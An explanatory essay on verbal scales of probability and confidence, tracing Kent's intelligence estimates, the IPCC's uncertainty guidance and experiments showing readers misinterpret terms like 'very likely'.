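# Verbal scales of probability and confidence under deep model uncertainty

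## Probability words, evidence and doubt about the model

A verbal probability scale is a list of words, each defined as a range of probabilities. Intelligence agencies use such scales when they warn of an attack. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for how probable an outcome is and a second for the strength of the evidence behind its findings. AI developers also report risks in words such as "unlikely" or "low confidence", including the risk that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale. Whether a scheme like the IPCC's should apply to those statements depends on how much readers can learn from the words.

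Suppose an engineer has to report on whether an old dam will fail in the next fifty years. If she writes that failure is "unlikely", her readers know the odds are against it, but not by how much. If she writes "10%", they have odds they could use for betting or insurance, but they don't know whether she based them on the records of a thousand similar dams or on a hunch. If she writes "the dam will fail (low confidence)", she is saying that her evidence for the claim is weak, and she gives no odds. Readers could easily take "low confidence" to mean that failure is improbable, but she could just as well use it for a dam in terrible shape whose walls nobody has managed to inspect.

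### Kent's table of odds

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Its key judgment was that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had agreed the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that a few days after the estimate was issued, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

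Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, the highest was 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. This shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department had. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, the heads of the agencies had approved it, and it was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series. Kent wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree for five months. The vague wording had probably hidden their disagreement, since a member who thought an attack improbable and a member who expected one could both accept "serious possibility".

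Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to give probability words fixed meanings. They began with eleven phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability, then attached odds to each. They soon gave this up because their evidence was too inexact to justify such fine distinctions, and readers would not have picked them up from the words. On their second attempt, they started from the odds and used five levels, each with a central figure and a margin.

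Kent called the colleagues who resisted the "poets", but he granted them one strong point: there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and such readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer has chosen the word. In a later introduction to Kent's essay, the CIA wrote that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". That verdict now looks premature, because two current standards keep his device of a short list of words tied to ranges of odds, with seven steps instead of his five. These are *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive for US analysts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). British analysts write the words instead of the percentages because, according to the guidance, most of their judgments do not rest on quantitative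 data and a figure such as 55% would look too precise.

| Kent | ODNI | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |
| (no step) | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Probable: 75%, give or take about 12 | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10 | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
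| Probably not: 30%, give or take about 10 | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| (no step) | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5 | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |

The engineer's 10% is "very unlikely" on the American scale, "highly unlikely" on the British one and "almost certainly not" on Kent's. None of the three allows plain "unlikely" for 10%, so an analyst bound by any of them could not treat her first two wordings as equivalent. Even Kent was inconsistent, listing "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which he centred on 30%, and then telling readers in a note that it meant about one chance in four. He also saw a problem that no table can solve, because a 30% chance of something grave is highly significant, yet an analyst who follows the table and calls it "improbable"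 will probably sound more dismissive than he means to.

Kent's first rule was that analysts should use "possible", a word he left off his scale, without any modifier and only for important matters on which they could give no odds. He gave the example of an officer briefing on a newly photographed airfield. The officer calls it "almost certainly" military because the only aircraft on it are military and the site resembles known installations, which makes the case about 90% of the way. He has next to no evidence on whether the other government will lengthen the runways, and it may not have decided, so "possible" is the safe word. (The British "realistic possibility", which means just under even odds, is the sort of phrase Kent wanted to ban.) The rule let analysts signal that they had no basis for odds, but it didn't help in the more common case where they have odds based on thin evidence.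 If the officer says "probably", as Kent allowed that a bolder one might, his reader cannot tell that estimate from a "probably" based on extensive evidence.

### Credence, calibration and kinds of doubt

The engineer's 10% is a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability. Two people can reasonably hold different credences about the same event if they know different things about it. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), gave the example of two men betting on the next draw from an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn contains both colours, so he must treat red as an even chance. The other knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so he puts red at 75%.

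Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models express doubt, that predictions given a confidence of 0.45 should be correct 45 times in 100 on average. A weather forecaster who says "10%" on two hundred mornings and sees rain on twenty of those days is well calibrated at 10%. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Good calibration also does not show that a forecaster knows much. Where it rains one day in ten, someone who says "10%" every morning without checking the conditions will be perfectly calibrated. The phrase "calibrated language" refers instead to words whose use a published scale fixes, and an agency can follow its scale exactly and still forecast badly.

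Much of the doubt behind a credence is doubt about a model. Suppose the engineer has a computer model that calculates the load of water against the dam wall and compares it with the strength of the concrete. She does not know the exact strength, so she runs the model many times with different values. Doubt about the numbers inside a model whose form she accepts is called parameter uncertainty, and she could reduce it by drilling core samples from the wall. But the model's form may also be wrong. For example, it may leave out water seeping under the foundations, and seepage may be what makes this dam fail. Doubt about the model's form is called structural uncertainty, or model uncertainty. Better figures for the concrete do not reduce it, and the spread of her results does not show it, because every run leaves out seepage.

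Doubt about a model's structure can account for most of a probability estimate. Suppose the model gives a 2.5% chance of failure, and the engineer has a credence of 80% that its form is right. If the form is wrong, she can only guess the chance of failure, and she guesses 40%. Her overall probability is then 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40%, which is 2% + 8%, or 10%. Four fifths of that total comes from her guess, which the model cannot inform. A colleague who saw the same runs and shared her 80% credence, but guessed 15% instead of 40%, would arrive at 5%.

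(Machine-learning researchers also use the term "model uncertainty", for a lack of knowledge about which model is best. As Ulmer and colleagues note, more training data can usually reduce it. For the dam, more data would help only if it bore on seepage.)

Deep uncertainty is wider still. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of how to plan decades ahead, defined it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. The dam would qualify if its engineers disputed whether seepage or flooding was the main danger. It would also qualify if they agreed on that but nobody could say how often extreme rain will fall in forty years' time, or if the town below the dam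 and the farmers who use its water could not agree on how bad losing it would be. The study recommended that planners look for a policy that does reasonably well across a very large number of possible futures, instead of the best policy under a best-guess forecast.

Knight drew an older distinction that lies behind theirs. He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot, and he thought the difference so great that a measurable uncertainty was hardly an uncertainty at all. The Yugoslav episode suggests that people can state a probability without dealing with risk in Knight's sense. Every member of Kent's board had some odds in mind, but the spread from 20 to 80 suggests that they had measured very little.

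### The same 10% with different support

Knight's stock example of a measurable hazard was the bursting of champagne bottles. No one can predict which bottle will burst, but a producer with enough bottles loses a nearly constant proportion and treats the loss as a fixed cost, like wages. Insurance does the same for fire by pooling many owners' buildings. A hypothetical champagne house has records of 10,000 bottles, of which 1,000 burst, so it gives the next bottle a 10% probability of bursting. If the bottles burst independently and nothing in the cellar changes, between 940 and 1,060 of the next 10,000 will very probably burst.

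A designer who puts the chance of failure at 10% for a dam of a kind that no one has ever built has no record of failures to count. She could start from the failure rate of all dams, of all structures in untried materials, or of first attempts at anything large, and each class would give her a different figure. Knight put such judgments in a separate category, which he called "estimates". In the passage that The Actuary's *Beyond Risk Management* reproduces, he described them as having "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". An estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe without precedent belongs in the same category.

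The two figures are identical, but new evidence can change them by very different amounts. If one more bottle bursts, the champagne house has 1,001 losses in 10,001, so its probability is still 10.0% and it would not change its prices. Suppose, generously, that the designer's experience of other structures is worth ten comparable cases with one failure among them. If a dam of the new kind is then built and fails, her probability of failure for the next one rises to 2 in 11, or about 18%. Anyone who had made long-term plans around her 10% would have to redo them.

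How well a probability is supported may not matter for a single choice that has to be made at once. Knight conceded that a man who knows nothing of the urn's proportions, if he must bet, has to bet as though the chances were equal, just as he would if he had counted the balls and found equal numbers. But most decisions can be delayed or made in stages. The owner of the new dam can pay for tests before filling the reservoir, or can fill it halfway and watch for a few years, and both are worth far more to him than a further count of bottles would be to the champagne house. To see that, he needs to know both the 10% figure and how well supported it is. The UK government gives much the same reason for its second scale, which rates the "soundness and stability" of a probability's foundations as high, moderate or low. Its analysts judge the information they have, how rigorously they have examined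 it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Readers can then see from the rating when a judgment is liable to change.

The American agencies were slow to adopt a second scale, for confidence. Kent's essay does not discuss confidence, as the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, pointed out in a history of the practice. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for each judgment and a letter for the quality of its sources, but later dropped the experiment. Explicit confidence levels remained uncommon until the early 2000s. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, used them without defining them. Congress then required reviewers to check whether analysts expressed uncertainty or confidence properly, and a 2007 directive told analysts to state confidence levels but did not define the levels.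 Senior readers complained that they could not follow sentences with both a probability and a confidence level. Since 2015 ODNI has forbidden analysts to put the two in the same sentence.

Even when analysts follow that rule, judgments of probability and confidence are hard to separate. The National Intelligence University offered two invented forecasts. In the first, analysts judge that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia and have moderate confidence in that judgment, which is plausible. In the second, they judge that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade but have low confidence, a combination the university called nonsensical. The weak sources and gaps in evidence that lower the analysts' confidence should also have kept them from judging an invasion almost certain. The university described the two judgments as "separate but not separable". It found agencies still revising their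 guidance as late as December 2018 and asked whether they should keep using confidence levels.

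## How the IPCC grades confidence and likelihood

The IPCC has to get far more people than Sherman Kent did to use words in the same way. Three working groups write its assessments. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. Each group's report can run past 2,000 pages and comes with a summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Authors have to use the same terms for uncertainty whether their evidence is a thousand runs of a physical model or a dozen sociological case studies.

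### How the scheme developed

In the first assessment, in 1990, only Working Group I used formal uncertainty language (O'Reilly, *Uncertainty*, 2022). Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment. They advised authors to express each uncertainty in a way that suited its type. Chapter teams adapted this advice to the studies they were assessing, and Working Group III did not adopt it, so readers still struggled to compare findings.

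For the fourth assessment, the IPCC (2005) issued a four-page guide with three sets of terms. Authors could describe the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement among experts, give a level of confidence, or state a likelihood. The guide defined the last two numerically. "High confidence" meant about an 8 out of 10 chance that a finding was correct, "medium confidence" about 5 out of 10 and "low confidence" about 2 out of 10, while "likely" meant a probability above 66%. An author who gave a finding an 80% chance of being true could therefore call it "likely" or express "high confidence" in it. A finding with "medium confidence" was by definition as likely to be wrong as right, which can't be what most readers took it to mean. In the assessment, Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II combined likelihood with confidence, and Working Group III used only evidence and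 agreement.

The fourth assessment brought the IPCC both praise and scandal. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed how the panel worked, and six of its recommendations dealt with uncertainty. The Council asked every working group to describe evidence and agreement in its summary for policymakers, and every chapter team to give a traceable account of how it reached its ratings. It asked authors to state probabilities only for well-defined outcomes supported by sufficient evidence, and to stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. It also asked the IPCC to print numbers alongside the likelihood words, and to survey experts formally where practical.

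The heads of the working groups had already begun to rewrite the guidance, meeting near Stanford in July 2010, several weeks before the Council reported. The result that November was the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010) by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues. Its biggest change was to remove the numbers from the confidence levels. In the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the heads of the working groups explained that this would prevent anyone from reading a confidence level as a subjective probability. They did not commit to printing numbers next to the likelihood words, and promised only to highlight the definitions more often.

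The IPCC left the 2010 note unchanged for the sixth assessment so that readers could compare the fifth and sixth reports, although according to O'Reilly it did develop new standard terms for risk. The note also seems to govern the seventh assessment, now in preparation. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, treats it as the guidance that authors work under. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a steering committee prepared for workshops in February and the panel did not endorse, still cites it as the basis for confidence statements. One aim of the workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's uncertainty assessments, so the IPCC may revise the note. But it does not appear to have published a replacement by the time of the expert review of Working Group I's first draft, scheduled for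 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026).

### From evidence to confidence

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask chapter teams to support each finding in their executive summaries with a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Readers who doubt a finding can check the reasoning there.

They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it. As one remedy, they suggest that each member write down an assessment before the discussion starts. If Kent's board had done this, it would have discovered its disagreement before it approved the Yugoslavia estimate. They offer less help with structural uncertainty. They say that experts tend to underestimate it and that authors should consider every plausible source of doubt, but their only suggestion for estimating its size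 is to look at how earlier estimates have shifted.

The team then chooses one of three terms for the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and one of three for agreement (low, medium or high). Evidence is generally most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of it point the same way. Agreement means agreement across the scientific community, not just among the authors of the chapter. It is not the same as consistency, because three weak studies can all find the same thing and still convince few people. The two choices place the finding in a grid of nine cells, and its position determines what the authors may do next:

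| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific instruction | No specific instruction | Confidence or probability if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement terms only | No specific instruction | Confidence or probability if possible |

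Where the table has "if possible", authors who can't go further report only the two terms, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". The gaps in the table are in the original, because Mastrandrea and colleagues give no separate rule for three of the nine combinations, including the ordinary "medium evidence, medium agreement".

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It generally rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula assigns a level to each combination of the two, so two teams that both find "medium evidence, high agreement" could reasonably report different levels of confidence. Authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting them. Where evidence and understanding are overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers.

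### The likelihood table

If the team can put a probability on the outcome, it can use the likelihood scale. The 2010 note lists seven standard terms and three more, marked here with an asterisk, that authors may use when appropriate.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
| Extremely likely* | 95% or more |
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
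| More likely than not* | Anything above 50% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Extremely unlikely* | 5% or less |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

The American and British intelligence scales divide probabilities into separate bands, but most of the IPCC's ranges are nested. An outcome with a probability of 97% is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". The engineer's 10% for her dam is "unlikely" and also at the upper limit of "very unlikely". The boundaries are "fuzzy", so an author can acceptably call a 64% chance "likely".

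The overlap lets an author whose model gives 95%, but who suspects that the model has left something out, fall back on "likely", which covers 95% and a good deal below it. But readers can't then tell this author from one who thinks the chance is 70%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution, or a specific range such as 90–95%, to any of the words, and they tell authors to use the language that conveys the most information. That should lead authors to choose the narrowest term they can defend.

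The scale is coarsest for rare events. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both one chance in a hundred and one chance in a million. If the event is a disaster, a government might act at the first probability but not at the second.

The IPCC tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They should report the state of the evidence and agreement instead. A person who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question may say "fifty-fifty", as the less informed man at Knight's urn had to. But if an IPCC author in his position wrote "about as likely as not", readers would assume that someone had studied the urn and found the colours roughly balanced. The IPCC had the same rule in 2005, but it was harder to defend then because "medium confidence" itself meant about 5 out of 10.

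### What criteria A to F allow

Paragraph 11 of the 2010 note lists six criteria, A to F, for matching the language to how much the authors know. The IPCC adapted parts of an earlier version from work by Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai on deep uncertainty in climate assessments. In 2005 it called the six criteria a hierarchy and told authors to go as far down it as they felt appropriate. The 2010 note dropped that word, but the criteria still run from the least knowledge to the most. The examples here apply them to the engineer's dam.

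| What the authors know | What they should report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. The variable is ambiguous, or they understand its causes poorly | Evidence and agreement terms, without confidence | How a warmer climate will affect seepage |
| B. The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms | Heavier rain will raise the risk of flooding over the wall |
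| C. The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms | Repairs will cost tens of millions |
| D. A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | The gates will last 20 to 40 years |
| E. The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high | The chance that the dam fails within fifty years |
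| F. A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high | The probability of each possible flood height |

Criterion E matters most for a single catastrophic event. Most of the engineer's 10% came from a guess, so she could hardly claim high confidence in it. Under criterion E she should not publish the 10% as a likelihood and would have to write something like "seepage increases the risk of failure (medium confidence)" instead. This protects the town from a figure that looks better founded than it is, but it also deprives the town of the only odds anyone has worked out, and a vague warning may be easier to ignore than a one-in-ten chance of being flooded.

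Criterion E is less strict than it looks. Elsewhere in the note, Mastrandrea and colleagues say that a probabilistic finding need not mention its confidence level if that level is high or very high, which implies that authors may publish a probability with lower confidence if they state that confidence level. IPCC authors have done so. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes a sentence that calls it "very unlikely", with "medium confidence", that average temperatures in 2016–2035 will be more than 1.5°C above those of 1850–1900.

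Mastrandrea and colleagues offer another way to handle rare disasters. When one finding depends on another, authors can grade the cause and the effect separately. For example, it might be very unlikely that the dam fails but virtually certain that a failure would flood the town. They recommend this particularly when the consequences are severe, and they also encourage authors to report on the tails of distributions, the extreme outcomes at either end. This is in tension with criterion E, since evidence is usually thinnest in the tails.

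### A projection of warming, from evidence to sentence

In 2007 Working Group I published a range for how much the world would warm by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999, under each of six emissions scenarios without climate policy. The finding predates the 2010 note, but the same steps fit it, and Working Group I documented unusually clearly how it reached the ranges.

The authors had several kinds of evidence. Research centres had run their full climate models on the same scenarios, producing a model ensemble. Other researchers had varied the approximations inside a single model. There were also results from simpler models, and from models that included the carbon cycle, the way land and oceans absorb and release carbon dioxide. Each method produced its own estimate or range through standard statistical techniques. But the ranges differed in origin and quality, and no formal procedure existed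 for merging them, so they combined them by expert judgment.

They settled on a range from 40% below the average of the full climate models to 60% above it. If the models warmed by 3°C on average, the range would be 1.8°C to 4.8°C. It extends further upwards because the models with a carbon cycle all showed that warming would leave more carbon dioxide in the air and so cause further warming. If the ensemble's models left this process out, their spread could not have reflected its effect, just as the engineer's runs could not reveal seepage.

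Under the 2010 procedure, the description of these methods would be the traceable account. Several lines of evidence that broadly agree would justify calling the evidence robust. If researchers also widely accepted the range, the finding would fall in the top right corner of the grid, which would support high confidence. Because the result is a range, criterion D applies, and the authors would assign it a likelihood and estimate how much structural uncertainty contributes. In substance, the published finding was that warming under scenarios without climate policy was likely to fall between 40% below and 60% above the model average. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means at least about a two-thirds chance that warming falls within this range, and up to about a one-third chance that it falls above or below it. These chances are conditional on the scenario, so they do not cover uncertainty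 about how much carbon dioxide people will emit.

The same assessment treated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, more unevenly. The authors judged a value between 2°C and 4.5°C "likely" and one below 1.5°C "very unlikely". They gave no probability for values above 4.5°C and wrote only that they could not exclude substantially higher ones. They were honest about the limits of their knowledge, but readers could not tell from the wording whether the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C, where the damage would be worst, was closer to 2% or 30%.

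### How authors use the scheme

Calibrated terms have become more common in the summaries for policymakers, rising from an average of 4.3 per page in the fourth assessment to about 11 in two special reports from 2019, on land and on the oceans and ice. Most of the growth has been in confidence levels, which made up between 79% and 98.5% of the calibrated terms in the summaries of those two reports and of the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. Evidence and agreement terms were common in the chapters but rare in the summaries, where the InterAcademy Council had specifically asked for them. The 2018 summary had none, and they made up at most 1.5% of the terms in the other two.

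The choice of scale also depends on who is writing. In the 2018 report, one chapter contained 71% of all the likelihood terms, and 42% of the report's authors with a background in Working Group I worked on that chapter. Some of this is reasonable, since those authors have more numbers to work with. But when one chapter gives a confidence level and another gives a likelihood, the difference may reflect the authors' training as much as the evidence.

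Low-certainty findings also tend not to reach the summary. In interviews, twelve authors who worked on the 2019 reports and two members of the IPCC's Bureau, its elected scientific leadership, all agreed that summaries should mostly present the most robust knowledge. O'Reilly cites one author who called the grading of a finding for the summary a "reality check". Space is short, and governments can fairly ask why they should read about something in which the authors have low confidence. Favouring robust findings is close to what Mastrandrea and colleagues recommended. But readers who see only the summary may think the science is more settled than the chapters indicate, and may miss poorly understood risks unless an author has fought to keep them in.

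The people interviewed mostly liked the scheme, but they applied it under great time pressure. Some teams added the calibrated terms at the end, once they knew which findings would reach the executive summary. Others had trouble avoiding the ordinary sense of "likely" in their drafts. They also disagreed about what the scales mean. Most converted evidence and agreement into confidence more or less mechanically, but two felt that assigning a confidence level meant personally vouching for the finding instead of describing the literature. One treated "very confident" and "very likely" as practically the same, while most thought of likelihood as the output of a model and confidence as a judgment about whether to trust it. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but they show that experienced authors can interpret the same four pages of guidance differently.

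In 2018, Kause and colleagues surveyed a larger group by emailing contributors to the sixth assessment and its special reports. 346 people opened the survey, though many skipped questions. Only 16 physical scientists answered the question about the guidance on confidence, and 13 of them (81%) said they followed it "always" or "very frequently", compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers.

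They also asked the authors what confidence level they would assign to seven combinations of evidence and agreement. Confidence rose with both, and slightly more with evidence. For low evidence and low agreement, only 12% of those who answered chose to give no confidence level. The rest assigned one, although this is the one combination for which Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report evidence and agreement alone.

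They also had trouble interpreting the likelihood words. Kause and colleagues asked them for the range of probabilities that best fitted "likely" or "very unlikely" when the phrase came with high or medium confidence, and counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the official range.

| Phrase shown to IPCC authors | Answers inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
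| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The test was harsh in that it would fail someone who answered "60 to 90%" for "likely", although the official boundaries are fuzzy. But that can't explain why accuracy fell so sharply when only the confidence level changed. With medium confidence, the authors gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. They seem to have treated weaker confidence as a reason to hedge the probability itself, even though the 2010 note defines "likely" in the same way whatever the confidence. This is sensible if the confidence level is a warning that the probability may be off, but it means readers can no longer rely on the official table to know what the authors meant.

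Some respondents doubted that their subjects fitted the scheme. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" This is a clear case of structural uncertainty. O'Reilly adds that case studies and interpretive social science are often difficult or impossible to grade in these terms. Because a finding needs a grade to count as "key", such work tends not to appear in the summaries.

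### Calibrated words in negotiations

Government delegates are the last people to work on the wording. From 26 July to 6 August 2021, they met online to approve, sentence by sentence, Working Group I's summary for the sixth assessment. O'Reilly followed the meeting through the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a service that reports on such meetings. The Saudi delegation opened by pointing to places where the text did not use calibrated language, and it raised the issue repeatedly.

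One dispute was over a statement of fact. In 1995 the IPCC wrote only that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2007 it thought it "very likely" that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. The 2021 draft called human influence on warming unequivocal, without any qualifier, and Saudi Arabia objected to the word. Delegates worked out a compromise that referred to the warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". India then argued that confidence and likelihood differed across the three. A co-chair replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Saudi Arabia then accepted the compromise with a small edit.

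Elsewhere, Saudi Arabia wanted to keep "main" instead of "dominant", arguing that "dominant" was not calibrated language and that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". The delegation had misread the IPCC's scale, on which more than 50% is "more likely than not", but "main" stayed. O'Reilly regards such interventions as a cynical use of the scheme to slow the meeting and cast doubt on statements that are hard to express in numbers. Some of the interventions may also have caught loose wording, and the record of the meeting doesn't show what the delegates intended.

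German delegates, by contrast, asked why the authors called it "virtually certain", and not simply a fact, that land will continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors explained that in the near term, or with little further warming, natural variability could temporarily hide the difference. Here the calibrated term reflected a real scientific reservation that the authors could defend on the spot. The meeting is too short for them to do that for every sentence, and O'Reilly reports that authors who foresee a long argument may leave a finding in the main report, where governments do not vote on each line.

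## What experiments show about words and numbers

Authors and delegates argue over single words in the IPCC's summaries, but much of that effort is wasted if readers understand the words differently. Psychologists have tested this since the 2000s by showing people sentences from IPCC reports and asking what probabilities the authors had in mind. Most readers give figures outside the official ranges, usually too close to 50%.

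### How readers interpret the IPCC's sentences

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers through an electronic newsletter at the University of Illinois and paid them $10 each. The volunteers were aged 18 to 71, and 60% were students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they moved a slider to show the probability they thought its authors intended, then the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. The terms "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" appeared in one.

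A control group of 65 people got no explanation of the terms, much like someone reading an IPCC finding in a newspaper. Another 67 saw the IPCC's table of likelihood terms and could reopen it at any time. The remaining 91 saw a range of percentages beside the term in each sentence.

The people without percentages in their sentences did badly, even when they had the table. These are the shares whose lowest and highest values both fell inside the official range:

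| Term | Official range | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

Kause and colleagues later gave IPCC authors a similar test, and half of them answered correctly for "likely" when it was paired with high confidence. The IPCC authors knew the scale better than the public did, although the two groups answered different questions.

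This is a strict standard, since a reader who thinks "very likely" means 85 to 95% fails it. Budescu and colleagues also used an easier test, whether the reader's single best estimate fell inside the range, and 53% of answers from these two groups failed that too. But some of the errors were too large to be explained by a strict test. For "very unlikely", about half the readers in each group thought that even the lowest value the authors could have meant was above 10%, and the table made no difference to that proportion.

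Nearly all the errors were towards the middle of the scale. The median reader in these groups took "very likely" to mean 86% and "very unlikely" to mean 33%, the top of the official range for "unlikely". One sentence said that average Northern Hemisphere temperatures in the late twentieth century were very likely higher than in any other fifty-year period in the last 500 years. A quarter of the readers took "very likely" here to mean less than 70%, though the researchers found it hard to believe that anything so low was intended. Almost two thirds of readers also put at least two of the terms in the wrong order.

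The pull towards 50% comes partly from the scale itself. The official range for "very unlikely" is at the bottom of the scale, so a careless or confused reader can hardly err except by guessing too high. Some of the sentences were also awkward. To get three for each term, the researchers rewrote four, and three of those became double negatives, such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who missed the "not" would naturally have given a high figure. This may have inflated the errors for "unlikely", where two of the three sentences had this form. It explains less about "very unlikely", because two of its three sentences came straight from the IPCC report and readers still did worse on it than on "unlikely".

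Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that Budescu and his colleagues found the same pattern in 2012 in a nationally representative sample of Americans, not just in volunteers from one campus. In that survey, people's readings varied with their ideology and their views on climate change, whereas the Illinois study had found no consistent relationship of this kind. Because the words are vague, someone who doubts climate science can take "very likely" to mean 60% without feeling that he has contradicted anybody.

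The largest study, from 2014, collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Half the design followed the IPCC's practice of using words in the text and giving a table separately, and in every sample readers placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones reported that the public's mean reading in Budescu's research was 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". Those means are 21 points apart, while the official ranges are at least 80 points apart. Means exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a few people who read a sentence backwards can shift them a lot, but the Illinois medians were also too close together.

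### Printing the numbers in the sentence

In the Illinois experiment, giving the numerical range every time a term appeared, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", cut the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. It helped most with "very unlikely", where the median estimate fell from 33% to 17%. The median for "unlikely" fell from 33% to 24%, and the median for "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%. The share of readers who put terms in the wrong order fell from 64% to 50%.

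In the 2014 study, a second group of participants saw the numbers in every sentence. These are the approximate shares of best estimates inside the official range:

| Term | Words in the text, table supplied | Words and numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

The shares for the two "very" terms roughly doubled. Readers' interpretations of the terms also became more similar across languages, which matters to a body whose readers include almost every government. In the 2012 survey, the numbers helped people regardless of their politics.

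But more than half the answers for every term were still wrong, even though the sentence gave the correct range. About two thirds of the people who read "very unlikely" with "less than 10%" next to it gave a best estimate of 10% or more. Some were presumably not paying attention. Others may have given their own view of how probable the event was, although the question was about what the authors meant. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and printing numbers would fix only inattention, because readers who gave their own view may have understood the IPCC and disagreed with it.

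Budescu and colleagues also tested whether readers notice how wide a range is. Some of the Illinois volunteers saw the official ranges, while others saw narrower ones within them, 5 points wide for the two "very" terms and 10 points for the rest. Those who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. For "very likely", the typical distance between their lowest and highest values was 11 points, compared with 23 for those who saw the official range. Their answers also fell inside the official ranges more often (39% against 22%), though this comparison favors them, because an answer slightly outside a narrow range may still fall inside the official one.

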